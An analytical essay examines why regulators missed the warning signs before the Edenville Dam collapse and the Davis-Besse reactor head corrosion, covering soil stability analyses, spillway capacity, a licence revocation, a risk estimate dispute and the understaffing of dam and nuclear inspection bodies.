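The first calculation of the Edenville embankment's safety factor, made in 1987 at a place where water was seeping out, gave 1.4. The recommended repair was not finished until 2012. The second calculation, in 1991, gave 2.12 for the normal lake level and 1.8 with water up to the crest. It used a soil strength measured on two samples that a laboratory had repacked for testing, and repacking can hide how loose the soil was in the ground.

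FERC saw the problem and in August 1993 told the owner at the time, Wolverine Power, that the data were "fragmented and incomplete", and that such long embankments needed more borings unless the existing ones supported the assumed strength. It asked for the borehole locations and logs. Wolverine's consultant instead sent the 1920s construction specification and stated that the builders had used the same material throughout. That claim isn't in the specification, which in any case shows only what the builders were supposed to do.

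In March 1994 FERC wrote again, noting that it still didn't have the logs. France and colleagues found no reply and no further letter from FERC. Later that year a new consultant considered the question and recommended a drilling programme for the summer of 1995, which apparently never happened. The same firm wrote the 2000 and 2005 reviews but did not mention its recommendation in either. The reviews of 2005, 2010 and 2015 all cited the 1991 result.

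By 2007 FERC was using the factor of safety of 1.80 from a 1987 study as a benchmark. When an engineer working for Boyce Hydro calculated lower factors for the same section of the dam, FERC asked why they were so far below 1.80. FERC's own staff had also calculated higher values than the engineer's. Nobody seems to have remembered that FERC had once challenged the assumptions behind the 1.80 figure.

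In 2005, a group analyzed how Edenville Dam could fail and listed 15 ways. The last was a slope failure caused by the lake rising above its historical levels, which is roughly what happened 15 years later. The group put it in Category IV, meaning ruled out, because of a 1991 calculation, when it should have reopened the question of whether such a failure was possible.

The same group looked at old construction photographs and realised that the builders had dumped the soil without compacting it. It rightly asked for a study of whether an earthquake could liquefy the dam, but it did not consider how loose soil affected the slope calculation it had just used to rule out a failure. The 2010 borings for the earthquake study found very loose sand beside the future breach. The study concluded that any likely earthquake would be too weak to matter, and nobody used the borings to check whether the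 slope would hold when the lake was high. Reviewers in 2010 and 2015 left the slope failure in Category IV without comment.

Engineers had also come to treat seepage as the sign of an unstable slope. Between 2004 and 2014 the owners strengthened about 30 per cent of the embankments, mostly where water was seeping out. The section that failed was steeper than either of the two that consultants had analysed, but it was dry, and FERC's inspectors repeatedly recorded how little seepage it had. Seepage is a real warning sign, but looking for it led engineers and inspectors to focus on other parts of the dam.

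France and colleagues calculated that the failed section would not have met FERC's requirements even assuming the same generous soil strengths. An analysis would therefore probably have led the owners to flatten or buttress the slope, which they could have afforded. That would likely have prevented the collapse, even though nobody was considering static liquefaction.

In 2001 a consultant reviewing Secord, the uppermost of the four dams, warned that its loose sand could liquefy without an earthquake. He had recently finished a doctorate under an expert in liquefaction. In the next five-year review another firm rejected the warning, partly because it distrusted the older borings, and the recommendation to strengthen the dam lapsed. Whether a review raised this danger depended a good deal on who wrote it.

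### Edenville's flood capacity

FERC worried mainly about a different danger at Edenville, that a flood would flow over the top of the dam. It required the dam to prevent this even in the probable maximum flood, an estimate of the largest flood that the most extreme plausible rainfall could produce. Engineers had known since 1978 that Edenville could not meet this requirement. But most people involved believed that the dam could handle about half of that flood, and the full flood is so rare that even one half its size seemed unlikely.

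The 2005 group had a more useful figure. It reported that the spillways could safely pass roughly a 200-year flood, meaning one with a 1 in 200 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. It then listed this as a reason why overtopping was "less likely". The chance of at least one such flood in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

That is about 5 per cent over 10 years, 10 per cent over 20 years and 14 per cent over the 30-year term of Edenville's licence. Those odds are high for a dam upstream of thousands of people. Nobody on the panel seems to have specialised in floods. The panel put overtopping in Category I because the dam failed FERC's standard, but it added no specific recommendation, since the owner was already discussing the spillway with FERC. One regulator later described the spillway's capacity to the investigators as "robust".

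The true capacity was even lower. The calculations assumed that operators could lift the spillway gates at least 10 feet, clear of the water, but the original hoists could raise them only about 7 feet. At high lake levels the bottoms of the gates stayed in the water and cut the discharge by about 27 per cent.

The owner knew that the hoists could not open the gates fully, and between 2012 and 2015 it built frames that could lift them further. After a test in June 2019, engineers advised against using the frames because they could injure the operators or damage the gates. New hoists were due in late 2020. They would have cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the owner had probably put them off because it expected to rebuild the spillways. With the gates fully open, the lake would have peaked about one foot lower, which might have saved the dam.

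France and colleagues estimate that a storm expected every 25 to 50 years produced a 100- to 200-year flood at Edenville, because saturated and partly frozen ground could not absorb the water. Frozen ground had also caused a flood in 2014 that overtopped and destroyed a small dam just outside Edenville's catchment. Michigan's environment department investigated that failure, but FERC was then responsible for Edenville, and neither regulator applied the lesson there. Engineers were working on whether Edenville met the standard for an extreme summer storm. Since it plainly did not, they had little reason to ask how small a flood could threaten it.

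### Thirty years of asking for a bigger spillway

At Edenville, FERC lacked information about the slope's stability because the analysis was missing. FERC could have insisted on borings, and the owner could have paid for the repair. But FERC had known for decades that the spillway was too small, and had told three successive owners.

In 2000 FERC told Wolverine to start work at Edenville in 2005. From about 2001 Wolverine said it could not afford the work, and the next owners, Synex and Boyce Hydro, said the same. A full upgrade would have cost $5 million to $10 million. The four dams together brought in roughly $2 million a year, and after running costs, debt payments and improvements Boyce Hydro had an average of about $68,000 left.

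Those figures came from Boyce Hydro, and the forensic team did not audit them. FERC could formally examine owners' finances but usually did not once a licence was in force, because it expected owners to comply whatever the cost. It therefore had little independent basis for judging whether an owner was unable or merely unwilling to pay. France and colleagues concluded that none of the three owners appeared to have enough money for the full upgrade. A partial upgrade might have been affordable, since a smaller extra spillway proposed in 2016 had a rough estimated cost of $1.6 million.

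FERC's powers did not fit the problem well, as the investigators' review of its options shows.

| What FERC could do | Effect on the danger | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fine the owner | None directly | Less money for the spillway, and FERC could not spend the fines on it |
| Order the lake lowered by 6 to 8 feet | In May 2020, a peak only about 0.2 feet lower | Less income from power |
| Order the lake drained | A large reduction | Costly new outlets, no power income at Edenville and fierce local opposition; FERC ordered this only in emergencies |
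| Order the owner to stop generating | Slightly worse, as water could no longer leave through the turbines | The four dams would lose about half their income |
| Order a controlled breach | Removed | Available only in an emergency |
| Revoke the licence | As for stopping generation | The same loss of income, and the end of FERC's authority over the dam |

The lake raised waterfront residents' property values and the counties' tax revenue, but neither the residents nor the counties had to help the owner pay for the Edenville dam. When the dam failed, a local body called the Four Lakes Task Force was arranging to buy all four dams and repair them for about $40 million. After the collapse, it was prepared to spend more than $200 million to restore the lakes.

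France and colleagues suggest that every dam regulator should be able to order a breach when the risk is unacceptable and the owner can't or won't reduce it. Residents would have fought such an order, but the prospect of losing their lake might have persuaded them to pay for the dam many years earlier.

### From FERC to Michigan

In June 2017 FERC ordered Boyce Hydro to comply, and in November it ordered the company to stop generating, but FERC and then a court suspended the second order. On 10 September 2018 FERC revoked the licence, the first time it had done so mainly because a spillway was too small. The revocation took effect on 25 September, and the state environment department, now called EGLE, became the regulator by default.

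Boyce Hydro contacted EGLE in mid-September to ask for a meeting at the dam the following week. EGLE replied that it had no authority until the 25th, and asked for recent inspection reports. Three days after taking over, it filed a freedom of information request for FERC's technical documents. EGLE had difficulty getting them because FERC treats such documents as sensitive, since they could help someone attack the dam. The dam had a 30-year record of non-compliance, and EGLE had to learn about it largely from Boyce Hydro, the company that had not complied. Boyce Hydro gave EGLE the 2015 safety review during a site visit on 4 October and supplied more documents over the following months.

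EGLE's engineers briefly inspected the dam during that visit, rated it "fair" and noted no concerns about the slopes. They also noticed that the lake was about four feet lower than usual, and that nobody had a state permit to lower it. FERC, which still regulated the other three dams, had ordered an inspection at Smallwood that required the lower level. The two regulators now oversaw dams on the same river but shared only limited information.

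The legal standard also changed. Michigan required the dam to pass only the flood from half of the maximum rainfall, which at Edenville was about 40 per cent of the flood FERC used. In January 2019 a consultant to Boyce Hydro, who had also written the 2015 review, reported that the dam met this test, but he had assumed that water would flow freely under the gates. EGLE questioned the analysis in March, obtained the measured gate openings and did its own calculation. By February 2020 it had established that the dam did not meet even the lower standard.

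EGLE deserves credit for finding, in about 16 months, an error that decades of earlier studies had missed. Unlike FERC before it, EGLE also had the power to order a breach, but it was still assessing the dam and had not built a case for one when Edenville collapsed three months later.

A complete hand-over would have helped EGLE with the spillway, but it's less clear that it would have exposed the weak slope. The 2015 review cited the reassuring stability calculation of 1991 and did not mention that FERC had challenged it. Someone would have had to find two letters from 1993 and 1994 among three decades of papers and notice that no reply followed. A list of unanswered questions would have been more useful to EGLE than the whole archive. France and colleagues doubt that EGLE would have raised the matter in any case, because regulators seldom question a slope that shows no cracks, slumps or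 new seepage.

A consultant to the Four Lakes Task Force inspected Edenville Dam between June 2019 and March 2020, saw that some slopes were steeper than designed, and recommended a stability analysis. The Task Force submitted the final report in June 2020, a month after the dam collapsed.

Revoking the licence may also have made the flood slightly worse. The powerhouse could have released up to 2,000 cubic feet of water per second, enough to lower the lake by as much as 0.8 feet. The investigators think, with hindsight, that FERC should have kept the licence in force and worked out a schedule with Boyce Hydro and the prospective buyer. FERC's policy was to discuss a licence only with the licensee, so the Task Force could not make its case to FERC before the revocation.

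### Who was responsible?

France and colleagues conclude that nobody can reasonably blame the failure on a single person or organisation. In their view, each party acted rationally given its own incentives, and the system of financing, reviewing and regulating the dams failed as a whole. The Oroville investigators concluded much the same about their case. The two teams shared two members, the engineers John France and Irfan Alvi, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

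The conclusion fits the spillway dispute well, since no party could have solved it cheaply alone, but it explains the slope less well. FERC asked a precise question, a consultant gave an answer that did not address it, and FERC stopped asking, although neither lack of money nor conflicting goals prevented it from sending a third letter.

Property owners sued the state for compensation, arguing that EGLE and the state's natural resources department had in effect taken their property by keeping the lake high to protect wildlife and by concealing the danger. After an 11-day trial in January 2026, Judge James Redford of the Michigan Court of Claims ruled for the state on 23 April (*Opinion and Order on Liability*, 2026). He found that the state did not control the dam's operation and had not abused its authority. Michigan Public (2026) reported his view that relentless rain had caused the disaster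 and that state regulators had "received by default" a dam with too small a spillway. Interlochen Public Radio reported on 27 April that a law firm representing 2,000 of the property owners intended to appeal (*'Fight is far from over' law firm plans to appeal Edenville Dam*, 2026).

The judgment does not settle whether the state regulated the dam well, because to win, the property owners had to prove that officials had taken deliberate action aimed at their property. Under Michigan law, poor supervision or a failure to act is not enough for this kind of claim. In a separate case in November 2023, a federal judge held the dam's former owner liable to the state for nearly $120 million, Michigan Public reported.

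### The reviews required since 2022

Oroville led FERC to re-examine its methods. An expert panel assessed the agency's annual inspections, five-year reviews and failure mode sessions, and recommended improvements to the reviews and sessions (FERC, 2018). New rules that took effect in April 2022 add a periodic comprehensive review to the Part 12D process for high-hazard dams, those whose failure would probably kill people.

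In a comprehensive review, engineers re-examine the dam's original design, construction records, repairs and performance. They also have to check whether earlier calculations were sound and covered the right parts of the dam. Engineers doing such a review at Edenville would have had to ask why two cross-sections were supposed to represent 6,000 feet of embankment, and at Oroville they would have had to compare the geology reports with what later reviewers had written about the rock.

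The old reviews were also supposed to be thorough, but in Edenville's six reviews, each consultant mostly updated the previous one. The new rules make it harder to rely on an old calculation without examining it. However, the owner still hires the reviewer, and FERC still has to notice when a recommendation in one report is missing from the next.

The 2022 rules also apply only to dams under FERC. If they had been in force in 2018, they would have stopped applying to Edenville on the day its licence ended. France and colleagues found that most states still relied heavily on periodic physical inspections and did not require comprehensive reviews, and they recommended such reviews for state-regulated high-hazard dams.

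## Why did the nuclear regulator miss the corrosion at Davis-Besse?

FERC's engineers usually saw Edenville Dam once a year, but the NRC had two resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. For about four years before March 2002, those inspectors had access to most of the evidence that acid was leaking onto the reactor. In the last few months of that period, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, also gave the NRC false information.

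### How acid got through six inches of steel

The cooling water in a reactor like Davis-Besse contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. A steel head, 18 feet across and more than 6 inches thick, closes the top of the reactor vessel. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head and hold the control rods. The nozzles are made of a nickel alloy that resists corrosion but can crack after years in hot water.

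Water that leaks through a crack normally flashes to steam and leaves dry crystals of boric acid, which do little harm to steel. Engineers at the NRC and in the industry expected this to happen on the hot reactor head. But some of the acid can stay wet, and it becomes more corrosive as the water around it evaporates. Tests had shown that wet acid could eat away as much as 4 inches of steel in a year.

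At Davis-Besse the corrosion happened underneath a crust of dry crystals, around a nozzle with a long crack. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute. The NRC allowed a plant to lose up to 1 gallon a minute from unidentified leaks. It allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel, but the plant's instruments could not show where such a small leak was coming from.

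The plant shut down on 16 February 2002 to refuel and to check its nozzles. In early March, the cracked nozzle tipped over while workers were repairing it. Sound steel would have held it upright. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the cavity beside it covered 20 to 30 square inches. Official accounts give different dates for the discovery, from 5 to 8 March. The acid had gone through the steel to a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

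If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the emergency systems would have had to replace it. If those systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. In May 2004 the NRC published a preliminary estimate that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed.

### The warning signs and who had them

After a nozzle cracked at the French reactor Bugey 3 in 1991, US plant owners studied the problem. They concluded that leaking acid could damage a reactor head, but that staff on routine inspections would see the deposits well before the damage became dangerous. The NRC agreed in 1993. It encouraged owners to develop better systems for detecting small leaks but did not require them to, and no owner installed one.

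Safety therefore depended on thorough inspection of the head. This was hard at Davis-Besse because staff could see the head only through 18 openings, known as mouse-holes, each 5 by 7 inches. FirstEnergy had put off a modification to improve access for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost.

| When | Warning sign | Who had it | Where it was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 and 2000 | Boric acid deposits on the reactor head | FirstEnergy, which described them in internal reports that resident inspectors could read | FirstEnergy did not recognise what they meant, and its replies to the NRC in 2001 did not match its own records |
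| From mid-1998 | Unidentified leakage well above its earlier level | FirstEnergy and the NRC | Neither understood it |
| 1998 to 2002 | Air coolers and radiation monitors clogged with boric acid, and from 1999 rust in the monitors' filters | FirstEnergy, the resident inspectors and some regional staff | FirstEnergy did not find the cause, and the NRC did not understand the sign |
| April 2000 | Photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head | FirstEnergy, which said it showed them to a resident inspector | The NRC did not understand them |
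| Spring to November 2001 | Cracked nozzles at all the other reactors from the same manufacturer | The NRC and the industry | The NRC understood the danger of cracks but let the plant run past its deadline |

A faulty relief valve caused most of the rise in unidentified leakage, from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, and an NRC inspection report called its efforts effective. The leakage then settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, at least twice the old level, but the NRC did not pursue the difference because the rate was still far below its limit.

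Staff had to clean the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although the coolers had seldom needed it before. The filters in the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times in four years. NRC inspection reports from 1999 called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel". The rust in the filters should have been harder to dismiss, because it could only have come from corroding steel.

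The resident inspector did not remember the photographs, though he had no reason to doubt that FirstEnergy had shown them to him. His colleague thought he had probably read the report containing them and had assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting the reactor. Work orders recorded that FirstEnergy had done so, but staff had left some of the acid in place because the restart schedule did not give them time to remove it all.

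The people who knew about the symptoms had little contact with those who knew about the hazard. GAO found that the regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 refuelling had not heard of the NRC's bulletins and letters on boric acid. Some NRC staff knew how fast wet acid could dissolve steel, but most did not. In 1999, the NRC had also closed the office it created after Three Mile Island to analyse operating experience. The closure may have made matters worse, although the office had never singled out boric acid as a serious problem.

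### What a good rating did

The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer. In meetings on plant safety, the NRC's regional office gave such companies much less attention than those with known problems. In its assessments of Davis-Besse between February 1997 and March 2000, the office mentioned the leakage once and did not mention the other signs.

The regulator's regional office sent its inspectors to plants that were doing badly. For two long periods it had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse, so the plant got fewer hours of inspection than normal. The office was short of these engineers during the 1998 and 2000 refuellings, when the reactor was open to inspection.

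Trust in the owner also affected what inspectors asked. In 1999 the NRC cited FirstEnergy for a violation after boric acid corroded the bolts on a valve. The company promised to improve its corrosion programme. Inspectors checked the improvements it had finished and reviewed its plans for the rest, but never went back to see whether it had carried them out. The NRC then dropped its inspection procedure for corrosion programmes because inspectors rarely had time to use it.

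In April 2000, the regulator introduced a new oversight system that kept minor issues out of inspection reports. The leakage at the plant continued, but because it was within the limit, inspectors no longer included it in their reports.

A good rating can sustain itself, because inspectors spend less time at the plant and find less, and the shortage of findings supports the rating. The low number of complaints from workers could also have misled the NRC. It received 10 allegations from people at Davis-Besse between 1997 and 2001, compared with an average of 31 at other plants, but it later found weaknesses in the plant's programme for letting employees raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation.

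Nobody knows how much difference a worse rating would have made. GAO was not certain that a full team of inspectors would have followed up the signs, because the inspectors did not consider them important. Still, concentrating inspectors on the worst plants makes sense only if the ratings are accurate, and Davis-Besse's ratings came partly from inspectors who had misread the evidence.

### Seven more weeks

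In the spring of 2001 the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. Earlier cracks had mostly run lengthwise. A crack around a nozzle is more dangerous because the pressure inside the reactor can break the nozzle off and force it out of the head.

In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. A thorough inspection required shutting down the reactor. Every owner of a highly susceptible reactor sent plans to meet the deadline, except the owners of Davis-Besse and of one unit at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan.

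FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown on 31 March 2002. NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) attributes this to a wish to limit workers' radiation exposure. The engineering consultants GAO hired, however, described significant pressure from the company for financial reasons.

NRC staff tested the proposal against five safety principles in September and found that the plant satisfied only one, compliance with the existing inspection requirements. They took the principles from guidance on licence changes because the NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. The staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of December. The NRC had issued such an order to an operating plant only once, in 1987, after it discovered control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

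NRC officials thought it very likely that Davis-Besse's nozzles were leaking, which the plant's licence prohibited. According to GAO, they believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground, but they could get that proof only by shutting down the plant. They based the draft shutdown order on a possible hazard instead. The NRC replied that nobody had raised a legal objection to the draft, and that legal weakness was not why the agency abandoned it.

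At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to its commissioners, and asked what the company could do to make the order unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, to run the reactor at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, and to have a dedicated operator ready to start emergency cooling by hand. The NRC accepted within days.

One NRC official called these measures "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. The staff did think a dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, but they learned after the decision that this person would also have other duties.

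Some of the staff were uneasy about the extension, but none told managers that a nozzle was likely to come loose. The NRC kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and took a year to give its reasons in writing. Its inspector general concluded that the NRC had acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC denied this, and GAO found nothing in the files that showed who was right.

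### The disputed risk estimate

The NRC's risk calculation used the same kind of multiplication as its precursor scores. The staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would break and cause a serious loss of cooling water. They took from FirstEnergy an estimate of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370, for the chance that such a loss would damage the core:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

That is about 1 in 18,500 per year. Under the guidance the NRC was using, it would generally refuse a change that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year. GAO therefore concluded that, even on the NRC's own figures, the risk was about five times what the guidance generally allowed.

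The NRC replied that this number was only an intermediate step, because nobody had proposed to run the plant for another year. It multiplied the number by the seven weeks in question, about 0.13 of a year, and gave the added risk as roughly 1 in 200,000, though the multiplication gives about 1 in 140,000. The NRC then compared its result with the annual limit and found the risk acceptable.

The NRC measured the total risk added during the year, while GAO measured how fast the plant was adding it. The NRC was right that seven weeks of operation are less dangerous than a year, but its method would allow a very dangerous plant to run if the period were short enough. GAO also found no evidence that the NRC had expressed the annual risk this way before February 2004, by which time the consultants had challenged the estimate.

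The consultants' more serious objection applies to both figures. The calculation considered only nozzles that broke off and ignored corrosion of the head, which was already happening. The consultants thought the real risk was probably unacceptable and that a proper analysis would have clearly supported a prompt shutdown. The NRC also had not calculated the uncertainty in its estimate, which they believed was large enough to make the estimate of little use.

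FirstEnergy's own analysis also wrongly excluded the four nozzles at the centre of the head, because the company considered them not susceptible to the dangerous type of crack. Three of the four turned out to have cracks right through them, and the cavity was next to one of these.

The NRC said in its defence that it had understood FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head, and that acid leaking onto a clean head does not corrode it. It also pointed out that none of the other leaking reactors of this make had corroded heads.

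### What FirstEnergy told the NRC

The NRC's accuracy rule applied to FirstEnergy's answers. In January 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC. According to the NRC digest, the employees made them while trying to persuade the agency that the plant was safe to operate beyond 31 December 2001.

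The NRC's task force had already noticed that FirstEnergy's replies did not match the plant's records. The discrepancies GAO listed concerned the acid found on the head in 1998 and 2000, how much of the head was visible to staff, and the results of earlier nozzle inspections. FirstEnergy had also blamed the deposits on leaking joints above the head. Its risk analysis counted 45 nozzles as inspected at each of the last three refuellings, but the NRC gave credit only for the 1996 inspection when it wrote up its decision in December 2002.

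The subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects, and prosecutors deferred the criminal case against it. The NRC separately fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million for failings that included those in its corrosion programme. This was still the agency's largest fine in 2024, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. By comparison, FirstEnergy had spent about $640 million on the shutdown and preparing to restart.

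A federal grand jury indicted three people. Jurors acquitted Rodney Cook and convicted David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko of concealing a material fact and making false statements. Both men received three years' probation and a fine, $7,500 for Geisen and $4,500 for Siemaszko. An appeals court upheld both convictions in 2010.

The NRC also tried to ban four people from the industry for five years. Two of them, Dale Miller and Steven Moffitt, settled, and Siemaszko accepted his ban. Geisen contested his before the NRC's licensing board, which set it aside because the agency had not shown that he probably knew his information was false. The jury had convicted him under a stricter standard of proof, so even after years of investigation, the board and the jury disagreed about what he had known.

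### Was the NRC deceived, or did it already know enough?

The admission and the convictions leave little doubt that people at FirstEnergy deceived the NRC in the autumn of 2001. It's less clear how much difference the deception made. The task force thought accurate replies might have led the NRC to find the corrosion a few months sooner. Those months mattered because the lining may have been only months from failing, but by then the acid had been corroding the steel for years. The NRC observed that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion.

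The evidence against the NRC is stronger for the period before August 2001. It knew about the leakage, the clogged filters, the rust and the weak corrosion programme. The senior resident inspector said he read the plant's reports on equipment problems every day. NRC officials already knew some of what FirstEnergy left out of its replies, and GAO argued that they could have obtained the rest by asking. The false record of cleaning in 2000 helped reassure the inspectors, but one of them said the photographs would not have worried him.

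The French authorities acted more readily on the same evidence. After cracks appeared in France, they required extensive nozzle inspections at every refuelling, with the insulation removed. Owners found it cheaper to replace the reactor vessel heads than to keep inspecting cracked ones.

GAO knew in hindsight where the acid had come from. It also did not examine FirstEnergy's conduct, because the Justice Department was still investigating the company, so its audit focuses on the regulator's mistakes. The NRC task force, which examined both the regulator and the company, called the event preventable and blamed the NRC, the plant and the wider industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks.

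If FirstEnergy had answered honestly, it would probably have lost the argument over the last seven weeks of operation. To find the leak earlier, the NRC needed someone who understood wet boric acid to investigate the deposits. It could have sent such a person during the 1998, 1999 or 2000 shutdowns.

### What the NRC changed

The task force made 51 recommendations. Senior managers accepted 49 and sorted them into four groups, as NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* explains.

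| Type of recommendation | Examples of what the NRC did |
|---|---|
| Cracking of nozzles | Ordered owners of susceptible plants to inspect the head's surface and test nozzles for cracks before they leaked |
| Operating experience and training | Set up a clearinghouse that screens event reports daily; trained inspectors to recognise the effects of boric acid |
| Inspection, assessment and project management | Told inspectors to follow up old, unresolved problems; began checking every three years whether owners kept a sample of their promises; set a minimum of 90 per cent coverage for resident inspector posts |
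| Leakage from the reactor system | Reviewed its leakage limits and commissioned research on better detection |

By March 2004 the NRC had completed 21 of the recommendations. It expected to finish another 17 that year and 6 in 2005, but had set no date for the remaining 7. (GAO had split two of the accepted recommendations, which brought the total back to 51.) Several of the unfinished items concerned leakage, including a requirement precise enough to distinguish a leak in the reactor vessel from leaks elsewhere.

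The NRC also issued new guidance for inspecting corrosion programmes. A later NRC status table lists that work as complete and every resulting finding as having very low safety significance. Those ratings are only as reliable as the NRC's judgement, and the NRC had also considered the signs at Davis-Besse minor.

In 2010 the new nozzle inspections found flaws in 24 nozzles on Davis-Besse's replacement head, along with a little boric acid that had not weakened the steel. The cracks had developed unusually fast, and the NRC required the company to replace the head again in 2011. This is good evidence that the NRC had learned to deal with cracked nozzles, but because the inspections were designed for that known hazard, we can infer little from them about how the agency would handle an unfamiliar one.

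NRC managers rejected two of the task force's proposals because they thought existing procedures were enough. One would have let staff review important industry reports that nobody had formally submitted to the agency. The other would have had the NRC study how owners weigh costs when they decide on inspections and repairs. At Davis-Besse, cost had delayed better access to the reactor head and, in the view of GAO's consultants, the shutdown.

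The NRC also rejected two of GAO's five recommendations. GAO wanted specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including the quality of evidence required. The NRC replied that its rules already covered the vast majority of cases and that senior managers should use their judgement in the rest. This reply was not very persuasive, because that discretion had produced the undocumented decision on Davis-Besse. GAO later recorded the recommendation as implemented.

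GAO also proposed a method for assessing each plant's safety culture, to give early warning of decline. The NRC objected that such assessments were subjective and would draw it into managing the plants. It said it had no plans to assess the competence of an owner's management (NRC, 2004). GAO answered that the NRC could do as regulators in several other countries did and track patterns of behaviour without telling managers how to run a plant.

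The NRC later moved closer to GAO's position. By 2014 it described weak safety culture as a root cause of the corrosion and had changed its inspections and assessments to better detect such weaknesses. In some circumstances it can now ask an owner to arrange an independent evaluation of a plant's safety culture.

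## How much does understaffing matter?

The NRC had two inspectors stationed at Davis-Besse, and they missed the corrosion. Michigan had two engineers for more than a thousand dams when Edenville collapsed. Understaffing may have contributed to both failures, but hiring more inspectors would have helped each regulator in a different way.

### How many people do the regulators have?

The average US state regulates about 1,734 dams and has 10 inspectors, according to *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks*, by the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO). Each inspector oversees about 173 dams, plus any new construction. The load may have eased a little, since *In an era of extreme weather, concerns grow over dam safety* (Leslie, 2019) reported about 200 dams per inspector.

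States differ widely in how many dams they have per member of staff. In 2019 Oklahoma had three full-time inspectors for 4,621 dams, or about 1,540 each. Lancaster (2025) reported in *Dam Safety Updates* that Texas had 36 staff in June 2025 for the 4,147 dams it did not exempt from its safety rules, or about 115 each, though some of the 36 may not be inspectors.

The number of dams per inspector is a crude measure, because most dams would probably kill nobody if they failed. ASDSO's *Dam Safety in the States* (2024) counted 13,421 high-hazard dams among the 86,538 that states regulate. With 10 inspectors in each state, that comes to about 27 high-hazard dams per inspector, a much more manageable number to visit.

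Michigan was far worse off than the average in 2020. After the Edenville dam collapsed, a team from ASDSO (2020) reviewed the state's dam safety programme and found two engineers and a manager who spent only part of his time on dams, equivalent to 2.3 full-time staff. They alone regulated 1,059 dams, 85 of them high-hazard. The reviewers called the programme "extremely understaffed" and recommended 11 posts, two of them for enforcement officers. An informal audit in 2006 had already recommended two more posts, but between 2018 and 2020 the programme shrank from 3.3 full-time staff to 2.3.

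The unit now has eight people, according to Michigan EGLE's *Planning to hold back dam disasters* (2026). That is roughly 130 dams each, counting the unit's head. The unit is still three people short of the recommendation.

The NRC is shrinking. According to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), it hired 72 people and lost 357 in the nine months to June 2026. It expected to use the equivalent of about 2,453 full-time staff over the fiscal year. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) reported that the agency's 2027 budget request was for 2,606, a cut of 7 per cent. The agency was already about 150 below that reduced number.

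NRC inspectors are also doing less. In 2025 the agency told them to complete the minimum number of checks that each inspection procedure allows. They had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and maximum, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains. The NRC also cut its main engineering inspection team from seven people to six and moved cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three. The government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 left some of that year's inspections unfinished.

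On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for deeper cuts to baseline inspection, which every plant receives however well it performs. Together with the 2025 changes and proposed cuts to security inspections, these reduce baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cuts by pointing to 25 years of improving performance and to areas where inspectors spent many hours and found very little.

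An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant. CNN also saw an internal proposal to cut emergency preparedness inspections by 56 per cent and reactor safety inspections by 30 per cent. The smaller cut to reactor safety inspections suggests that the NRC was trying to protect the inspections it considered most important. Whether it chose correctly depends on how well it understands the plants.

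### Visiting, reading and interpreting

A regulator can have too few people to visit facilities, too few to read the documents it receives, or too few who understand what they see and read. ASDSO's reviewers found signs of all three shortages in Michigan.

Bridge Michigan's *Michigan dam safety program underfunded, understaffed, slow to enforce* reported that the state, with only two engineers, often left inspections to contractors hired by the dam owners. Leslie found that about half the states required owners to arrange and pay for inspections. This arrangement saves the regulator a visit but makes the information less independent.

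Someone also has to read the contractor's report and check that the owner acts on it. Michigan's database of dams could not remind staff when an owner's reply to a violation notice was due. An owner could therefore ignore a notice, and the two engineers might be too busy to remember it. FERC had far more staff and still lost track of its 1994 letter about Edenville's soil.

The amount regulators have to read is probably increasing. US dam failures and emergency interventions to prevent them rose from an average of three a year in 1994–2003 to 76 a year in 2014–2023, according to figures from the conservation group American Rivers, published by the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2026). Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase, but each recorded case still gives a regulator something to follow up.

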